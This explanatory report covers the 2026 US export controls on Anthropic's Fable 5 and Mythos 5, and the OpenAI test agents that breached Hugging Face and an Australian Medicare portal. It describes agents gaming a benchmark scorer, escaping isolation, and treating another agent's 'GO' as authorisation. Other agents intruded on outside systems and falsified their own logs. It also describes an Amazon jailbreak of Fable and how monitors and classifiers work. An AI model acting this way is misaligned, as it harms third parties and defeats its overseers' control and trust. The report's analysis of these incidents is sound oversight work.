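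Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but it can't distinguish a Canadian living in Ohio from her American neighbours. Many people also reach a model through another company's software. A note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that businesses might have to control this indirect use too, including through internal tools and agents. If the hypothetical water utility's agent had run on Fable, the utility might have had to find out the citizenship of every technician who used it.

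The problem was smaller for Mythos, because Anthropic already knew which organisations had it. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. American customers who lost the models had a reason to complain to their own government.

On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners. Mint's *Trump administration clears Anthropic to roll out Claude Mythos 5* cites a Reuters report that the list contained more than 100 companies and institutions. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. A French engineer at an approved bank in New York could therefore use Mythos 5, but a bank in Paris could not.

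Fable stayed unavailable until the department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored access worldwide the next day. Mythos returned more slowly outside the United States. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply it but was still coordinating with the government over which foreign partners could have it.

### Why showing technology to a foreigner can be an export

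The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the law through regulations, which define "technology" as the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, such as the design drawings for a machine.

A foreign engineer who studies those drawings in Texas can take the knowledge home without shipping anything. The regulations therefore treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The person's country is the one where they most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Permanent residents of the United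 States do not count as foreign persons, so the order covered fewer people than the phrase "foreign nationals" suggests.

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public comment period that a new regulation normally needs. Commerce has often used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the Anthropic order's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

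Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, a group it linked to the Chinese state, shows that this risk was real. But the regulation concerns specific countries, and Lutnick's order also covered a hospital in Denmark.

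### Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

These rules are hard to apply to a hosted model because the model never leaves the provider's servers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things that Commerce might be trying to control: the model's weights, its outputs, and access to the running model.

The models' weights fit export control law best, but ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Some of those employees might be needed to repair the safeguards.

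Some outputs could also count as technology. For example, an explanation of how to build a controlled hacking tool might be information necessary to develop that tool. But Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not identify any such outputs or controlled items. Most of Fable's outputs, such as emails or spreadsheet formulas, have nothing to do with controlled items.

Access is the hardest to fit into the law. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. It has also written that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

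Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of reconstruction does not bring object code under the rule, it is hard to see why it should bring a hosted model under it.

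Harvard Law Review also mentions an exception for widely disseminated software, which Anthropic might have used because Fable was on general sale. This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that users never receive the model, because Anthropic would then not have disseminated it. A court could hardly accept both arguments, although lawyers can make both.

The government's best argument is the practical one that a spy who wants to break into a network needs to use the model and has little use for a copy of it. As Reddie puts it, access to capability is what crosses borders. A law that covers only possession therefore misses much of the danger. That is a reason for Congress to change the law, but it does not show that Commerce already had the power to control access.

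No court settled the question. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued in federal court on 23 June to have the order cancelled. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce could still send a similar letter to another developer, which would restart the dispute.

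### The Amazon report and the new classifier

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing. They had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to get the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, assessed the report at Anthropic's request. In iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused their first request but complied when they asked for defensive work. They then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris argued that Anthropic could not remove this ability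 without making the model worse at fixing software.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model.

The comparison shows that the results in the report were ordinary, but not how much further the technique could have gone. Finding out would require trying it on problems that Mythos can solve and weaker models cannot. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-level models, but gives no results from such a test. Administration officials claimed the opposite in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's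 full cyber abilities.

A jailbreak of Fable also does not explain why the order covered Mythos, which had fewer safeguards to bypass. Mint relays a second reported reason, that Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company the government believed had ties to China. If that was the main worry, Commerce could have required a licence for that customer alone, which is closer to how "is informed" letters are normally used.

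Although Anthropic considered the risk small, it trained a new classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only the technique in the report, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one. The classifier also makes Fable block more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

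The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Their view of the old safeguards matters more, because those were in place when Lutnick sent his letter and their weakness had supposedly made the order necessary. Even if Anthropic's summary is accurate, the researchers could still have considered the remaining risk too high.

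### The safety margin

Anthropic's classifiers block clearly harmful cybersecurity requests, such as those to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as those to search for flaws. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic also has them block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this the safety margin. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable than for any earlier model.

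As an invented example, suppose the classifier rates how dangerous each request looks from 0 to 100. Ambiguous requests start at 50 and clearly harmful ones at 70. With a safety margin of 20 points below the ambiguous range, the classifier blocks everything rated 30 or more. A user then finds a trick that makes any request look 15 points safer. A probably harmless request drops from 40 to 25 and gets through. A harmful request drops from 75 to 60, and the classifier still blocks it. Getting that request through would take a trick worth more than 45 points.

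Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it mostly gets the model to answer requests inside the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them. Anthropic considered the Amazon technique minor and said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable.

A classifier with a wide safety margin blocks many harmless requests, so a jailbreak may produce nothing dangerous. An official who hears that researchers have jailbroken Fable therefore cannot tell whether they got help with a routine repair or a working attack on a power grid.

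### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic therefore proposed four criteria for rating the severity of a jailbreak and is developing them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. A hypothetical case shows how they might apply. A researcher finds a way to make Fable write working exploits for one manufacturer's pump controllers, something no weaker model can do. The method takes an expert about 40 attempts and a day of manual corrections. Someone then posts it on a public forum.

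| Criterion | What it measures | Score for the invented jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools | High, because weaker models cannot write these exploits |
| Breadth | How many different attack tasks it works for | Low, because it works for one manufacturer's controllers |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn it into an attack | Low, because it needs many attempts and expert work |
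| Discoverability | How easily other people can obtain the technique | High, because the method is on a public forum |

Anthropic's first outline does not explain how to combine the scores. Averaging them would give this jailbreak a middling score, which would be too low if hundreds of water utilities use these controllers to dose chlorine. None of the four criteria directly measures how much damage an attack could do. Anthropic considers damage when it decides how to respond, and its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastating effect on power grids or banking systems. A utility would want a fast response well before attacks reached that stage.

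The scores can also change quickly. Discoverability was low until the forum post, and ease of weaponisation would rise if someone wrote a program to automate the 40 attempts. Even so, a shared scale would have helped in June. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique scores low on capability gain, and officials who disagreed could have said which score they thought was wrong.

### What Anthropic agreed to

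In the letter withdrawing the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases, including those of future models. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes the passage. Anthropic described its commitments in more detail:

- It will give selected government bodies early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, and provide staff to help with the tests.
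- It will promptly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share new safeguards and threat reports, and take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws.
- It will set up teams for joint research on government priorities and provide computing power for testing.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

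Some of these commitments continued work that Anthropic had already done with US agencies for nearly two years, so the new concessions are smaller than they appear from the list. The larger uncertainty is what happens if the government dislikes a test result. Anthropic promised time for testing before a broad release but did not promise to wait for permission. However, Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The White House later denied approving model releases.

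### The emergency argument and the objections

The case for acting first is that Anthropic could easily switch Fable back on, but nobody could take back exploit code that the model had already written for a stranger. In Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export attorney similarly argues that officials can stop access first and judge the technical merits later. On 12 June, officials had a report from a company with real expertise, about a model whose underlying abilities Anthropic itself considered exceptional. If the report had been as serious as they feared, spending two weeks on testing before acting could have been harmful.

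Officials also say they tried persuasion first. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, claimed that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and that Anthropic refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be partly right, since Anthropic may have been willing to fix Fable but declined to withdraw it before seeing the evidence.

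Even if the emergency was real, it justifies a brief suspension better than 18 days under a letter that gave no reasons. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence when the order arrived. A company cannot quickly fix a problem without knowing exactly what the government objects to, so the lack of reasons may have prolonged the emergency. Commerce could have kept sensitive details out of the letter and still told Anthropic which results to reproduce and what would end the restriction.

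Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and that their review was not required (S&P Global (2026)). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, so an application to export a single item can be reviewed by more departments than this order was. Kessler said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the part of Commerce that does such work.

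On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the notice and interagency procedure that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access. The answers would matter even if the jailbreak had been severe, because other developers would learn from them how to avoid a similar order.

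The strongest objection is that the order was disproportionate. A rule based on nationality is a poor response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal can use the same technique as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, the order would have left Fable available to every American with the weakness still in place. Commerce could instead have asked Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 for a week while it tested the safeguards. That would have covered both Americans and foreigners, and everyone could have kept using Fable for other work.

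More than 100 security experts signed an open letter calling for the controls to end. According to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, they described models of this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and said that suspending them hurt defenders. These two claims are in tension, since defenders lose little if other models are just as good. The letter is more convincing on the narrower point that the skill in the Amazon report was widely available. By Anthropic's description, Mythos 5 was better than any other model at harder work, so losing it did matter to the defenders who had it.

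Some observers suspected that the administration was singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already labelled a supply chain risk. Pentagon head Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to control comparable models from other companies. But before the controls on Anthropic ended, officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners, so their concern about cyber abilities extended beyond one company. Unlike the order to Anthropic, this request was not backed by criminal penalties.

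Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. He did not think more regulation would improve national security. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined procedure. Anthropic also supports a government power to block unsafe releases, if the law sets out a fair and transparent process for using it.

### What the order meant for other countries

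Foreign customers lost little in practice, because they had used Fable for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. The order mattered more for planning, because it showed that the US government could cut off allied users overnight without consulting their governments. When access was partially restored on 26 June, the approved organisations were American, which made the difference in treatment explicit. The European Commission warned that security was a shared problem and that measures should not discriminate against partners, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

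The suspension coincided with the G7 summit in Évian, France. Li (2026), in *G7 AI fight moves to who controls frontier model access*, wrote that the debate had moved from safety pledges to who may use the strongest systems and whether governments can switch them off. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports, however, that European leaders at the summit met Trump, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and other AI companies without discussing the order.

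RUSI sees the order as part of the "securitisation" of AI, in which officials present an issue as an urgent threat and then decide it in a small group, outside normal political debate. RUSI accepts that frontier models deserve attention from security agencies, but it objects to secret criteria and to terms that each company negotiates alone, because a company in a dispute with the government has little power to refuse. It contrasts this with the EU's AI Office, which can demand access to models under published legal rules.

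RUSI expects other governments to respond by building their own models or relying more on open-weight ones. Washington cannot switch off a downloaded model, though open-weight models may be weaker. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, already builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. RUSI thinks China could gain influence this way, even though the control was meant to keep American technology from Chinese military intelligence.

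RUSI proposes shared, published standards to make access more predictable, based on familiar security principles such as least privilege and time limits. Governments would also apply them to their own access. For example, an agency testing a model for cyber risks would get the access it needs for the test and lose it afterwards. The standards would not stop a government from using an emergency power, but a company or an ally could cite them when objecting.

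### The block on British testing

Three months after the order, the US government reportedly also restricted which allies could test new models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch, but in September Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1. British officials suspected that the White House had asked for this, though the Financial Times could not confirm it. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to give AISI their new models until American authorities had tested them.

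A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* explains that the aim was to review the models and protect American systems before sharing the models with partners. Yet only weeks earlier, AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The two accounts are compatible if American testers tested the model first.

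Testing in sequence makes some sense if a new model can find serious flaws in government systems. But a model developed in a hurry might reach the public before AISI could test it. AISI has published much of the independent evidence on what frontier models can do in cyberattacks, and CAISI has a far smaller budget. Delaying AISI's tests therefore also harms the United States, because a weakness that AISI would have found before release may stay open for longer. Both teams could test at the same time and send urgent findings to the developer and each other.

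*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reports that in October the White House again allowed American developers to give AISI early access to their models. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, says the reversal covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and credits it to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister.

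Narayan confirmed the change on 12 October. Asked how long it would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. But he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models.

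## OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face and an Australian government portal

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI ran these agents itself, so there was no customer identity or nationality to check and no outside account to ban. The two best-documented cases are the intrusions at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and at a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

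### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The agents that entered Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company uses such tests to learn what a model can do and which safeguards it needs before release. The models therefore ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

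Before July, none of OpenAI's models had ever correctly answered 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw did not allow an attack, which the test's designers had not realised. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

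OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Some got around both limits. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work by assigning tasks to each other. METR estimates that one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others.

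On 9 July, an agent took control of part of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Two days later, agents entered Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on dozens of its servers and gained administrator access to several groups of servers. They also accessed a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

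From 13 July, the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network, where they eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

### What the agents were after

Agents with impossible tasks worked out within hours how to produce the right flags without solving the tasks. Some had read the public paper on ExploitGym, which says that an answer counts only if the agent used the intended flaw. In their written reasoning, these agents assumed that the scorer would check their transcripts for this. METR concluded that the intrusion seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, since the agents already had the answers. OpenAI's scorer did not check for use of the intended flaw and would have accepted the flags they already had, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

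Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out what it could do, according to Fortune (2026). This is worrying for other organisations because they usually judge their risk by asking who would want to attack them. The hypothetical water utility has no obvious enemies and little worth stealing, but an agent might still target its network if the network appeared to contain information useful for an unrelated task.

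Several agents recorded doubts. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway. Another paused until a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and treated this as authorisation, although the sender had no authority to give it. Others left the message board, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Refusals by some agents are a weak safeguard at this scale, because even if 99% of the 1,200 agents had refused, 12 would have continued.

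OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. During a run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their test environment for ways to cheat, and the training process rewarded some of this. OpenAI also believes that training agents to work in teams led some to cooperate without permission. It now trains models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

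### The missed warnings

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board, and other agents reaching the internet without permission. When heavy agent activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it did not know how significant those observations were. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, which also erased the message board. OpenAI then restarted its tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

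Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. On 16 July, it announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous agent and reported it to law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Three days later, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual use of credentials on its internal network. OpenAI connected this activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day.

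By then, more than a week had passed since the agents first entered Hugging Face's systems. The alert concerned only what they were doing to OpenAI. A developer that watches only its own network for damage may therefore miss what its agents do elsewhere.

OpenAI has a tool that monitors chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident. OpenAI also reports that the standard instructions and software around ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

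OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. That gives staff little time to investigate, but hundreds of agents can still do a lot in 30 minutes.

The outside investigation could not check all of OpenAI's claims. Its three researchers spent six days at the company and looked mainly at the period from 7 to 13 July. They did not assess the May warnings, the later attack on OpenAI's network or the planned remedies. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though they say these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions,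 apart from removals noted in the report.

About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained some false entries, because agents had found a way to make it look as if they had run a different command. The falsifications were small, but they support the advice of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners that agents should not be able to alter the logs of their own actions. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that these investigations could take weeks or months.

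### The Medicare statistics portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an experimental agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The agent lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia.

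The model retrieved public and non-public files there. OpenAI later told the agency by email that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he believed no personal information had been exposed.

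Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The intrusion took place early on 19 June, eastern Australian time. It was still 18 June in the United States, so Albanese and others give the earlier date.

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
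| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after reviewing past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 14 September | The staff begin checking whether the reported flaw is real |
| 15 September | Services Australia informs the national cyber security centre |

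The Prime Minister's office and several of the responsible security bodies learned of the incident nine days after the email. By then, about three months had passed since the intrusion, mostly because OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it. The government could have reacted faster to the email, but OpenAI should not have sent an urgent warning about a government system only to a mailbox that staff checked once a day.

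At a parliamentary hearing in October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He accepted that it should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports several other findings from the hearing:

- OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, some of it non-public.
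- Kwon called the Medicare breach "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email.
- OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving agents that did things their users had not intended.

These numbers could rise, as OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of data for further incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitors models during tests and receives an alert if they use the internet in unexpected ways. This monitoring had allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales within 48 hours about another case of unauthorised access, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026).

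Kwon's admission about discovery is probably the most important result of the hearing. Hugging Face, a technology company, noticed hundreds of agents in its systems, but Services Australia missed one agent in an old portal. A small water utility would probably do no better, so organisations like these depend on the developer to tell them about an intrusion.

### Other companies' incidents and the Astra tests

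Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. According to Anadolu Agency, a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. In October, its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that the company had searched hundreds of millions of records and found no such cases on Australian websites.

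The UK AI Security Institute tested how often a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra went beyond its assigned targets without being asked. The tests ran in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web reported in September that Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software or services that the real targets rely on.

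The newer model therefore completed such attacks more than four times as often. But the figures count only completed attacks, so some of the increase may reflect greater skill rather than more attempts.

The 29.2% rate was measured with the classifiers off, so it does not estimate how often Astra would do this for an ordinary customer. It is more informative about a developer's own tests, such as OpenAI's, which also ran models with reduced safeguards. The much lower rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Cyber comes from a different model and test.

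### The American inquiries

In September, Senator Josh Hawley began investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the FTC inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role at Hugging Face, so the incident cannot have prompted it.

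In an inquiry, a senator can press a company for documents and draw public attention to its answers, but cannot fine it. The FTC can act against a company that promised stronger containment than it used, without proving that the company intended harm. Consumer protection law could therefore be easier to apply to an agent's actions than criminal law. But the FTC would still need to show that the conduct met the legal test, and a failed safeguard alone may not meet it.

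### Australia's 18 recommendations

The Australian government ordered a rapid review in September. On 10 November, it published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but did not release the review itself. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese suggested national security was the reason for withholding it.

Several recommendations ask the government to study an option, so accepting them does not yet change the law. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the three that matter most for AI companies:

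- Recommendation 3 asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for agents that carry out cyber attacks or otherwise behave in ways their developers did not intend.
- Recommendation 4 asks it to explore ways of encouraging prompt reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protections for companies that disclose them.
- Recommendation 8 asks officials to consider criminal penalties for serious breaches of regulation and a separate "failure to prevent" offence. The offence would apply to a company responsible for developing a model that causes harm, if the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

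Other recommendations concern the government's own defences, including AI training for agency staff, stronger basic security and fewer systems that anyone can reach from the internet. This last measure could help against any kind of intruder, and agencies can start on it without a new law. Agencies responsible for national crisis plans also have until the end of 2026 to report how AI could affect the hazards those plans cover, according to EconoTimes.

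On the same day, the government announced a new AI safety regulator and six duties for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. The companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and adapt to updated standards. The first duty matters here because both OpenAI incidents involved models that the company was still training or testing, which a law limited to products on sale might not cover.

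*Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, notes that the government has yet to define "frontier AI company", "notifiable incident" or "rapidly", or to set the penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Until then, companies decide for themselves whether to report incidents, as OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament. LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website* reports that both companies said they would welcome a legal duty to report.

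The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would carry out the evaluations and investigate serious incidents. METR's investigation suggests this is a problem, because even specialists with access to OpenAI's records could not examine everything in the time they had.

### Computer-crime law and intent

If a person had entered the Medicare portal in the same way, police would have asked whether that person meant to do it and knew they had no permission. Computer-crime laws usually require intent or knowledge of this kind, which protects someone who opens the wrong file by accident. Under Australia's Criminal Code, for example, a person commits an offence if they intentionally access restricted data and know that they are not authorised to do so. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act likewise covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation.

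An AI agent is not a person in law, so courts do not treat its written reasoning as criminal intent, even when the agent writes that an attack is unauthorised. Prosecutors would have to look for intent among the people at OpenAI. Nothing in OpenAI's or METR's account suggests that an employee wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The late May warnings could help show that OpenAI was careless, which is different from intending a break-in.

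No court has considered whether the agent broke the law when it accessed the Medicare data. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says it broke no current law, which is firmer than the evidence allows. The same article reports that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* cites an ABC report that government sources thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken the law.

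A victim might have more success with a civil claim. A negligence claim depends on whether a company took reasonable care and caused a loss, so the victim does not have to prove intent. But Services Australia could find it hard to prove a loss, because the agent took non-public statistics and does not seem to have accessed patient records. To sue, a victim also has to know that the intrusion happened and who caused it.

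### Arguments over developer liability

Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke wants to close the criminal-law gap. He said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". A failure-to-prevent offence would close the gap by making liability depend on what the developer did to prevent harm rather than on what it intended.

On the public facts, OpenAI would have some difficulty defending its conduct in the Hugging Face incident under such a law. It had seen unauthorised internet access in May, and it restarted dangerous tests in July without a monitoring system it already used elsewhere. OpenAI could argue that it had tested the isolated environment, that the agents found previously unknown flaws, and that the staff responsible for the restart did not understand the earlier warnings. A court would have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have made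 sure those staff understood the warnings.

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because the companies are too rich for fines to deter them. Personal liability could make executives take warnings like those in May more seriously. But it would be unfair to imprison an executive for a decision that depended on information staff never passed on, so the law would need to specify what executives must find out for themselves.

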